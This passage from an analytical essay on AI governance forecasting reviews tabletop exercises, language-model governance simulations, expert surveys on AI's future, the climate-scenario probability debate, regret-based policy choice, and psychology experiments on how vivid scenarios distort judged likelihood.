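independent games. Nobody has measured ρ for these games, but suppose it is 0.3. The 26 games are then worth about 3.1 independent ones. Doubling the number to 52 raises this only to 3.2, and however many games the organisers run, they cannot get past 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. To learn more, they would have to make the games less alike.

Disagreement between players in the same game is also informative, since they all started from the same scenario. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

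So the failure a game reaches may depend on who plays. People who believe in a first-mover advantage might act quickly but abandon the checks on their own power, while sceptics might keep the checks but act too late. An organisation that invites mostly people who already work on AGI will see more of the first failure and could easily conclude, wrongly, that governments tend to fail this way.

One way to make the players more realistic is to invite the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of their cabinets. RAND Europe ran the programme with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the Canadian research institute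 Mila. Officials know things that a scenario author may not, such as which ministry would refuse to share its data. But all three exercises used RAND's "Day After" method and drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. If all three cabinets worried about the same gap, the cause could be a weakness common to European governments or the material that all the players were given.

### Language models as players

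Computer simulations seem to offer a way around the shortage of players. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, had language models play seven governance scenarios, each with three roles. A frontier developer wanted to deploy quickly while appearing to comply with the rules, and a regulator tried to prevent harm using only the powers the rules gave it. The third role varied by scenario, for example a foreign provider of computing power, a subcontractor or a rival state. The models took concrete actions over two rounds. The researchers told them the situation and their own incentives, but not which failure to expect.

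The researchers had already coded each scenario with a "bottleneck", the safeguard whose failure mattered most. One of their worked examples concerns a law that requires domestic cloud providers to report large training runs. A developer rents computers abroad, where the requirement does not apply, and the regulator never hears about the run. The bottleneck is the law's coverage, so higher fines at home would not help, but an agreement with other countries to report such runs might.

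After each simulation, a separate run of the model used the transcript to identify the safeguard whose failure had led to the bad outcome. Its answer matched the researchers' label in four of the seven scenarios, where the bottlenecks were timeliness, containment, verification and resilience. When a different model was given the transcripts, its answers matched in five.

Le and colleagues say that both results are compatible with chance, because with seven scenarios the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 25 to 84 percent in the first test and from 36 to 92 percent in the second. This is correct if chance means a coin toss. But their worked examples use six bottlenecks, and somebody picking one of the six at random would match on about one of the seven scenarios. Four or more matches would then happen only about 2 percent of the time, so the agreement is probably not due to chance.

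That still doesn't mean the role play produced the answers. The models might have reached the same ones by reading each scenario's description without playing the game. For instance, if the cast includes a foreign provider of computing power, a model can easily guess that the developer will go abroad. The reader of the transcripts also had to say which safeguard failed, which leaves little room for a scenario in which the regulator succeeds. A fairer test would give a model the same seven situations without role play and count how many bottlenecks it named correctly. If it also got four or five, the simulated moves would have added nothing to the diagnosis.

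Le and colleagues also took 11 historical failures for which an official inquiry had named the cause. A model that was given only neutral facts about each case, and no roles to play, picked the same cause as the inquiry in eight. It may have seen some of these inquiries in training, since the cases include Fukushima and the Post Office Horizon scandal. The researchers had coded eight of the 11 cases themselves, and only four of their codes matched the inquiry's finding. On Fukushima, the inquiry emphasised a regulator too close to the industry, while the researchers had coded a lack of resilience. So even if the simulation had matched their codes in all seven scenarios, the codes might have been wrong.

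In the three mismatches in the first test, the models tended to pick the earliest safeguard that somebody could exploit, while the researchers had coded the later one that finally failed. Both answers can be right about the same chain of events. A government that wants to stop the failure cheaply might prefer to know the earlier one.

Le and colleagues also compared role play with ordinary prediction on real policies. Models predicted whether a policy would help or harm each affected group, with 1 as a perfect score. A single model that read everything at once scored 0.77. Separate models that each reasoned for one actor scored 0.65, and three rounds of messages between them raised this to 0.70. The separate models did worse because each one overlooked the other actors. But they also produced a record of offers, refusals and alliances, which an analyst can search for moves that nobody had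 considered.

In simulations with 13 actors, the models formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese member. When the researchers added one line of instructions telling the models to reach across the divide, 37 of 72 coalitions did so. Le and colleagues rightly conclude that the divide was a strong default in the models and not a limit on what the actors could do, so the first result does not show that the US and China cannot cooperate on AI.

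### Games that could come out differently

Organisers could learn more from the same number of games by varying them on purpose. The U.S. Naval War College (2017) did something like this for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its researchers expected the outcome to depend on what the attack did, what it hit and who was behind it. In their game, attacks were most likely to grow into a national security incident if they hit civilian nuclear power or sectors with close links to the rest of the economy. Other attacks also caused deaths, but their effects spread less. Because the targets differed, the researchers could identify which ones led to escalation and advise the government where to concentrate its resources.

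The most important thing for AI governance games to vary is the starting condition. Le and colleagues did this in a separate simulation, where models representing politicians, voters, companies and others estimated the chance that a government would adopt two measures. One was a licence for training frontier models, the other a duty to report large training runs:

| Starting condition | Licence | Reporting duty |
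|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche political issue | 8% | 18% |
| An AI-related attack has hit the power grid | 82% | 82% |
| Voters blame AI for high unemployment | 72% | 72% |
| The economy is shrinking | 8% | 72% |
| An election is approaching | 18% | 62% |

As the researchers say, these numbers are not forecasts, and they depend on the incentives the models were given. But the results show that testing a single starting condition can mislead. A team that simulated only ordinary times would conclude that licensing is politically hopeless, and one that began every game with an attack would conclude the opposite. RAND's games, which involve crises, are closer to the second case. Players who start in an emergency may agree on drastic measures much more easily than a legislature would the year before, when those measures would have to pass.

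A stronger series might vary three things. Half the games would begin with AI ahead of governance, and half with capable regulators already in place. Half would have players who work on AI, and half would have players such as hospital managers, insurers and local officials. In half the games, governments would start with a capability that earlier players had asked for, such as a rapid analysis team, to test whether it changed the outcome. Playing each of the eight combinations three times would take 24 games, two fewer than in the larger of the two RAND reports, and about 650 player-hours at the average size of RAND's games.

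With 24 games, each comparison would have 12 on either side, enough to detect only large effects. If a government failed to act in time in ten of the 12 games without the analysis team and in four of the 12 with it, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If the numbers were eight and four, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in five even if the team made no difference. The organisers would also need to rotate several umpires between the combinations. Otherwise, one umpire who believed in analysis teams could produce the whole effect.

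Finally, the people who decide what failed should not know what the organisers hope to find. Two coders could read each transcript separately, with any mention of the umpire's expectations removed, and choose from a list of failures fixed in advance, which should include "no failure". The organisers should publish how often the coders disagreed. This is more work than collecting feedback at the end of a session, and senior officials may not like having a transcript. A recording would also discourage some of the frankness that DGAP values in games, so organisers might have to settle for an observer who notes the moves without the names.

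## Expert surveys and the dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

Players in a game react to a crisis the organisers chose. With a survey, researchers can instead ask several hundred experts what they expect and compare their answers. But an expert's expectation does not by itself give the probability of a scenario, and many scenario builders do not want to assign one.

### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

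The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to place the world of 2035 on two axes. The capability axis runs from two or three actors who can build frontier AI to dozens. The governance axis runs from common, enforced rules in all major countries to a competing framework in each one. Together they give four worlds:

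| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Diffused capability** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 survey responses. More than 80 percent of respondents put governance on the fragmented side of the scale, and 52 percent scored its coherence below 30 out of 100. (Brandt and Segal presumably reversed the scale here, since 0 on the slider meant fully coherent.) Respondents were more divided on capability, with 46 percent on the concentrated side and 54 percent on the diffused side. Only 10 percent chose a capability score between 40 and 60, so an average would describe an outcome that few respondents expect.

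These figures imply that at least 26 percent of respondents expect Contested Hegemony, at least 34 percent expect Fragmented Multipolarity, and fewer than 20 percent expect either of the two coherent worlds.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. CFR asked where the world would be on each axis, not how likely each world was. If every respondent thought fragmentation had a 55 percent chance, they might all put the slider on the fragmented side, and the result would look unanimous even though each of them thought the opposite outcome was almost as likely. CFR also asked respondents how confident they were, and Brandt and Segal report a lot of humility in the answers.

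The sample is narrow. CFR recruited mainly from its own members and a network of partner institutes. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. Only 32 percent of the oldest group expected concentrated capability, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. But giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall figure only from 46 to about 49 percent, so the overall split does not depend on the sample's age mix.

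CFR also asked how seven events would change respondents' answers if they happened within three years. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 53 percent thought a conflict between the US and China would fragment it. CFR writes in its summary that more than 70 percent see an accident as the most likely trigger for change, but respondents said only what an accident would do, not how likely it was or whether something else would come first.

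Only 5 percent of respondents expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, so people who disagree about who will build frontier AI largely agree that institutions won't keep up. This resembles a convergent failure, but the other 95 percent did not all predict failure, because respondents could also answer that institutions were neither lagging nor keeping pace.

### Percentages for slow, moderate and rapid progress

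The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, comes closer to asking for the probability of a scenario. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who answer new questions every month. In the first round, in mid-2025, the experts read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

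- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard scientific problems.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in any American home.
- **Rapid progress:** No freelance software engineer can outperform AI, which compresses years of research into months or less and can run a company as well as a very good chief executive.

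The descriptions cover what AI can do at a reasonable cost, not how widely people use it. On average the experts gave 28 percent to slow progress and 23 percent to rapid progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress.

The panel estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was, although Murphy and colleagues call these figures chances. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a more careful wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23 percent of panelists will say the world looks most like rapid progress.

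The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that 70 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 10 percent will choose it otherwise. If the expert predicts that 23 percent will choose "rapid", that implies a 22 percent chance of rapid progress. If the expert instead thinks the shares would be 60 percent and 20 percent, the same prediction implies a 7.5 percent chance.

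A later study used similar descriptions but asked for probabilities. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents gave the chance that an expert panel would judge each scenario the best match for 2030:

| Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| 38 superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
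| 401 members of the public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62 percent, almost the same as the economists' figure.

Because respondents choose the best match, the three scenarios cover every possible future, unlike the detailed stories in earlier sections. But each category is very broad. A complete halt in 2026 would count as slow progress, and superintelligence as rapid.

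The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. The middle half of the AI specialists' answers for slow progress ranged from 16.5 to 60 percent. The respondents may not be typical, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts FRI contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers to correct for some of this and found little change.

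Sarma and colleagues list framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. They note that the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researchers may have learned from events. They may also have followed an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away, which fits 2047 but not 2061. Surveying the same people repeatedly can help distinguish these explanations by showing who changed their mind and when.

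A panel can also improve its questions. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 2026) reports that a later LEAP round asked when rapid progress would arrive. Better questions don't guarantee accurate forecasts, though. Murphy and colleagues report that both experts and superforecasters in a 2022 FRI tournament significantly underestimated AI progress up to 2025.

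### Why some scenario builders refuse

GO-Science leaves likelihoods out of its 2026 scenarios because it distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It argues that neither more data nor a probability calculation can resolve this kind of uncertainty.

CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and look at the decisions that lead to it, and thought ranking the paths would make that harder. This worry is reasonable, because if a minister hears that a scenario has a 5 percent chance, the discussion may end there, even if the scenario would be a catastrophe.

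Both organisations still give readers some indication of likelihood. GO-Science writes that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030, and that it expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated. CFR's respondents were split on concentration by 2035, so the second forecast is contestable, and without a probability readers can't tell how confident GO-Science was. CFG estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. It then noted that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was a score of 1.21 by the end of 2025, the same as its own figure for Take-off, the fastest scenario. Readers could take this as a sign that forecasters expected Take-off, although it concerns only one test in one year.

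Readers who are given no probabilities may also supply their own, and equal ones are the easiest to choose. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the OECD presents four classes of scenario for 2030 and calls all four plausible, which a hurried reader could take to mean 25 percent each. Equal weighting also gives different results depending on how the scenarios are grouped. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario would get 20 percent as one of five scenarios, but 33 percent as one of the three technological trajectories into which GO-Science groups them.

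### The argument over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists had this dispute in public a generation ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The scenarios left out new climate policy, much as GO-Science leaves out new UK policy. The report described them as equally sound and gave them no probabilities. In 2001 the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

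The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to leaving scenarios without probabilities in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001). He argued that governments needed to know whether 5.8°C of warming was a remote possibility or a serious danger in order to decide how much to spend on preventing warming. He also argued that if specialists did not estimate the odds, people who knew less would.

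Schneider also warned against treating every temperature in the range as equally likely, because the range combines uncertainty about emissions with uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds. Suppose emissions and climate response are each equally likely to be low, medium or high. Of the nine combinations, only one is high on both, while three produce a mid-range temperature. So even someone who weights the scenarios equally should not weight the temperatures equally. The chance of passing a dangerous temperature also depended heavily on which scenarios and climate models an analyst included.

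Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the emissions report, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, which do not exist for the population, technology and politics of the next hundred years. These depend on each other and on choices that people have yet to make. A scenario is an answer to a "what if" question, and they feared that giving scenarios probabilities would replace an admission of uncertainty with expert opinion that looked like science.

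Schneider accepted that the probabilities would be subjective, but thought explicit judgements by specialists were better than hidden ones by everybody else. The IPCC had refused to supply probabilities, but within the year others did, as Schneider had predicted. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, also from 2001, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave the emissions scenarios equal weights and calculated a 90 percent range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Grübler and Nakicenovic could fairly reply that this range was the sort of false precision they had warned about.

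For AI, Schneider's case for probabilities is stronger when the question is what systems will be able to do in 2030, because forecasters will soon learn whether they were right, unlike those who forecast emissions for 2100. His case is weaker when a scenario depends on what its readers decide. A government choosing whether to sign a treaty needs to know what would happen if it signed, and gains little from an estimate of the chance that it will.

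### Forecasts for one branch at a time

A *conditional forecast* states how likely an outcome is if a particular branch comes about, without estimating how likely the branch is. In a pilot with FRI, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. Somebody who thinks 2027 is far too early can still give a useful answer.

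Karger and colleagues asked economists for conditional forecasts of the American economy. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5 percent in the late 2040s overall, and 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid by 2030. The range around the second figure was wide, from 1 to 7 percent. The conditional forecasts also show that the economists disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected AI to advance at different speeds.

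Readers who reject the experts' probabilities can still use the experts' conditional forecasts. For 2030, the median economist expected AI to use 2.3 percent of American electricity if progress is slow, 4.9 percent if it is moderate and 7.4 percent if it is rapid. Weighted by the economists' own probabilities, these forecasts average about 4.2 percent, close to the 4.0 percent the economists gave when asked directly. A small gap is expected because medians do not combine exactly. A reader who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 20, 30 and 50 percent would get 5.6 percent.

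Conditional forecasts are harder to use for choosing a policy. If governments mostly adopt strict AI rules after serious accidents, countries with strict rules will have had more accidents. An accurate forecast of accidents "if strict rules are adopted" may then be high even if the rules prevent some. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by telling respondents to estimate only a policy's own effect and ignore the political conditions under which it might pass. The median economist thought retraining grants would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2030 overall and 0.2 points under rapid progress.

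Nobody can check most of these forecasts directly, because only one branch happens. They also take a lot of expert time. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on risks from AI) built four scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop to forecast risks and the effects of policies. The workshop had about 20 participants, but on average only five or six answered each question, and the organisers warn against treating the results as authoritative.

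### Strict rules or light rules

Even with good conditional forecasts, a government must still choose a policy. Suppose it must pick strict or light rules for AI before it knows whether progress will be slow or fast. The costs below are invented and include both the burden of the rules and the damage they fail to prevent. *Regret* is a policy's cost in a scenario minus the cost of the best available policy in that scenario.

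| | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Light rules | 1 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest regret doesn't need probabilities to choose strict rules, because it only has to compare 3 with 20 and pick the smaller regret.

A government that wants the lowest expected cost needs *p*, the probability of fast progress. Strict rules have an expected cost of 4(1 − p) + 10p, or 4 + 6p. Light rules have an expected cost of 1(1 − p) + 30p, or 1 + 29p. Strict rules are cheaper when

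4 + 6p < 1 + 29p

which means that p must be greater than 3/23, or about 13 percent.

If "fast" means FRI's rapid scenario and the other two count as slow, strict rules are better at the economists' estimate of 14.0 percent, and light rules are better at the superforecasters' 12.6 percent. Strict rules are also better if four or five scenarios, one of them fast, get equal weights, so a reader who adopted equal weights without thinking would choose strict rules without noticing. The disagreement between economists and superforecasters is less serious than it looks, though, because the two policies perform almost equally well near the threshold. Light rules are only 0.22 worse than strict ones at 14 percent and 0.10 better at 12.6 percent.

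The damage estimate can matter more. If the damage from light rules under fast progress is 15 instead of 30, the threshold rises from 13 to 37.5 percent. If it is 100, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. Two ministers who agree on the chance of fast progress could still want opposite policies. In the study by Karger and colleagues, too, participants disagreed more about the effects of capable AI than about how fast it would develop.

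Minimising the largest regret has the same problem because it uses the same cost estimates. The result also depends on which scenarios are in the table, but not on how likely they are. Strict rules would still have the smaller maximum regret if fast progress had a one-in-a-thousand chance, although their expected cost would then be about four times that of light rules. If the table also included a third scenario in which AI advances fast but does little harm, so that strict rules cost 25 in lost benefits and light rules cost 1, the largest regret from strict rules would rise to 24, and the government should switch to light rules. Deciding whether that scenario is plausible enough to include therefore determines the policy, even though nobody has to state a probability.

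*Robust decision making* tries to reduce this dependence by testing policies against far more futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer model to run each candidate policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, often comparing the results by regret. They look for the conditions under which the leading policy fails, revise the policy to address them, and test it again. They ask only at the end how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice. In the small example, that threshold was 3/23, or about 13 percent. A decision-maker may find it easier to say whether the probability of fast progress is above or below the threshold than to give an exact figure.

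Redesigning the policy is often the most useful step. The government could start with light rules, hire technical examiners, and draft strict rules that take effect once AI systems pass a set threshold. Suppose this staged plan costs 2 if progress is slow and 12 if it is fast. Its largest regret in the original table is 2, and it has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of fast progress is between about 5 and 50 percent. The estimates from economists, superforecasters and the public all fall in that range, so the government can choose the staged plan without deciding which group to believe.

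*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) recommends similar policies. It reports on a guide for policymakers that favours reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and keeping the ability to adapt, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability or severity of many AI risks.

Robust decision making still relies on a model that links policies to results, and on someone's choice of which assumptions to vary and how far. A future that the model cannot produce will not appear in the tests, however many runs the analysts do. The staged plan also assumes that officials will recognise fast progress in time to bring in the strict rules. If they notice late, and the plan costs 25 under fast progress instead of 12, it is not the cheapest option at any probability of fast progress.

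## Experiments on how describing a future changes its judged likelihood

The experts on FRI's panel read a description of each future before they estimated how many colleagues would choose it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that describing a future, or just asking someone to imagine it, can make it seem more likely without adding any evidence. Most of their experiments used students and everyday topics, such as elections or cars that won't start, but a few tested professionals.

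### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

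Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to explanation, reasoning that people who explain how an event might happen supply causes that make it seem likely. Carroll tested this by asking some of the students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. He concluded that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind (the *availability heuristic*), and that imagining it once makes it come to mind more easily. If he was right, imagining a scenario can make it seem more likely even when its argument is unpersuasive.

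Imagining something can also change what people do. In a 1982 experiment by Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who imagine or explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true, then ask how well it fits the evidence. This assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, and they give less weight to alternatives. On his account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

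A stress test requires participants to assume that an event has happened. An official working out which agency would switch off a runaway AI model, for example, may spend a day assuming that the model has run away. The exercise may be useful, but nobody should ask the official straight afterwards how likely that event is, because having assumed it can change the estimate.

Public debate can have a similar effect. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) conclude that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier whatever the evidence shows. They describe how leading researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) warned of remote risks from newly created organisms. People praised the researchers at first, but the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, many participants forgot that the dangers were hypothetical,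 and the researchers soon regretted their warning. The paper's newspaper data also fit this conclusion but are less conclusive. People's estimates of how many Americans die from each cause correlated with the number of deaths reported in newspapers (about 0.70), but editors may also report what readers already worry about.

### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a short questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

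The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. But the group that read about the invasion gave an average of 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent in the group that did not. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few large answers.) Tversky and Kahneman published the result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and called the error the *conjunction fallacy*. They also found the error among 245 undergraduates. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, giving an average of 2.2 percent. The other half judged the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, giving an average of 3.1 percent.

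Adding a detail seems to make an event sound more likely in large part because the detail suggests a plausible cause. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. Another version asked about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, so that age could no longer explain the heart attack. Only 29 percent of 90 students then made the error of rating the combination as more likely than the heart attack alone.

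Adding a cause raises an event's judged likelihood most when readers have not already thought of that cause. In a third problem, one group of students considered whether a convicted smuggler had killed one of his employees, and another group considered whether he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. Of the students given the motive, 50 percent ranked the killing as more likely than the smuggler being a drug addict, compared with 23 percent of those not given it. Tversky and Kahneman report that mentioning a motive raises the judged probability of an act when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not obvious. Scenario writers look for such causes, because a cause that every reader already had in mind would make a scenario dull.

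One objection is that the forecasters may have learned something. Those who had not thought of an invasion of Poland, and then read that it could lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations, had good reason to think a suspension more likely. This is a fair defence of their higher estimate, but it implies that the estimate of the first group, which read only about a suspension, was too low. It also implies that people who read about one cause should raise their estimate of the outcome from all causes combined. Another objection is that the first group took "a suspension" to mean "a suspension without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* answers that each group saw only one of the statements, so the first group had no invasion to rule out.

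Both average estimates in Istanbul were below half a percent, so neither group of forecasters was predicting a break. This kind of error matters most when an estimate is near the threshold at which a decision changes. In the example with strict and light AI rules, strict rules became the cheaper choice once the chance of fast progress passed about 13 percent. Mentioning the earthquake raised the students' estimate of the flood by a factor of about 1.4. If a detailed scenario had the same effect on a minister's estimate of fast progress, it would raise it from 10 to 14 percent and reverse the decision.

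### What the description leaves out

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (including the battery, fuel system and ignition) and a seventh for "All Other Problems". One group of students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups did the same with trees without three of the six named branches.

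Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "other". One of the shorter trees omitted the starting system, the ignition and mischief (such as vandalism), so those failures belonged under "other" and its share should have risen to 46.8 percent. Slovic and colleagues report that it only doubled, to roughly 16 percent. Students assigned the remaining 31 points to the three branches still shown. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did almost as badly.

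The students with the shorter tree assigned to "other" about a third of what belonged there. If readers of a scenario set did the same, and the scenarios covered 30 percent of the probability, readers would give the unwritten futures about 23 percent instead of 70, and the set would seem to cover 77 percent. A failure with a 90 percent chance in every scenario would then seem to have an overall probability of at least 69 percent (0.77 × 0.9), when the scenarios support a minimum of only 27 percent (0.3 × 0.9). Nobody has shown that the proportion carries over from cars to scenarios, but even a much weaker effect would make a small set look like good evidence.

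In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought the car was more likely to start. So omissions can mislead readers in either direction. If a set of scenarios leaves out ways for governance to fail, readers may feel too safe. GO-Science and CFG mostly left out mild futures, so their readers are more likely to overestimate the danger.

A later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three possible reasons why people underestimate the "all other" branch. They may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The first reason applied broadly, the second added to the underestimation when the categories were unclear, and the third explained none of it. Telling readers that a scenario set is incomplete may therefore do little good, since they may believe it and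 still be unable to think of what is missing.

### One outcome in several pieces

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Tversky and Koehler built a general theory on results like this in *Support Theory* (1994), proposing that people assign probability to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" means the same as "death from an accident", but people usually judge the longer description more likely. Describing the alternatives to an event in more detail makes the event itself seem less likely.

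People may judge drowning more likely when a researcher mentions it because they assume the researcher had a reason to. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People couldn't think the researchers had picked the digit for a reason, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

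Experts also overestimate the likelihood of political futures after considering them in detail. In the scenario exercises that Philip Tetlock describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists worked through several possible futures for a country, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The exercises impaired the judgement of flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, more than that of experts committed to one big idea, because flexible thinkers could more readily see how each story might come true and so found more of them plausible.

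The CIGI scenarios show how this could affect a comparison. Hypercompetition, Hyperpower and Rogue ASI all assume superintelligence by 2030. To use invented numbers, a reader who rates them one at a time might give them 10, 8 and 7 percent, which implies at least a 25 percent chance of superintelligence by that date. The same reader might have said 12 percent if asked directly about superintelligence. The estimates would differ only because the set splits one outcome into three stories.

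Splitting an event into examples can also lower its judged likelihood, as it did in some later experiments when the description listed unusual examples. A list of far-fetched ways for an AI agency to fail could therefore worry readers less than simply saying that it might fail. The finding fits the idea that people judge a description by the examples it brings to mind. Because the effect can go either way, subtracting a fixed amount from estimates cannot correct for it.

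### Eight likely steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as in the ten-step example about *AI 2027*, is one defence against a convincing story. If the first audit story has eight steps at 80 percent each, the probability of the whole path is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

Readers who find each step of the story convincing may feel that the whole is about 80 percent likely, which is nearly five times too high. The result is also very sensitive to the individual estimates. If each step has a 70 percent chance instead of 80, the path has a probability of about 6 percent, so a writer who is slightly too confident about every step will make the path look three times as likely as it is.

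But the outcome can still be likely, because other paths may lead to it. If the accident never happens, a scandal over AI in banking could produce the same audit law. The agency would have the same trouble hiring examiners, and its audits would also find nothing. Let *r* be the probability of toothless audits in all the futures where the eight-step path breaks somewhere. Then

P(toothless audits) = 0.17 + 0.83r

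If *r* is 0.1, the outcome has about a 25 percent chance. If *r* is 0.5, it has a 58 percent chance, although the path itself is no more likely than before. This is the earlier coverage formula applied to a single scenario, so the path's probability alone only limits the outcome's probability to between 17 and 100 percent. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps has shown that this path is unlikely, but needs a separate argument that the outcome is unlikely.

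To estimate *r*, an analyst can take the steps one at a time and ask what would happen if each failed. If the hospital accident didn't happen, some other event could easily take its place, so the accident mainly affects the date. But if the agency could hire good examiners, the audits would probably find something, so its inability to hire them matters a great deal to the outcome.

People who think in scenarios can also underestimate failure. Tversky and Kahneman warned that the method makes outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan's failure. Suppose a licensing system for AI developers depends on eight safeguards, each of which works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. A scenario in which a particular safeguard fails will seem far-fetched,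 since it has only a 5 percent chance. But the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent.

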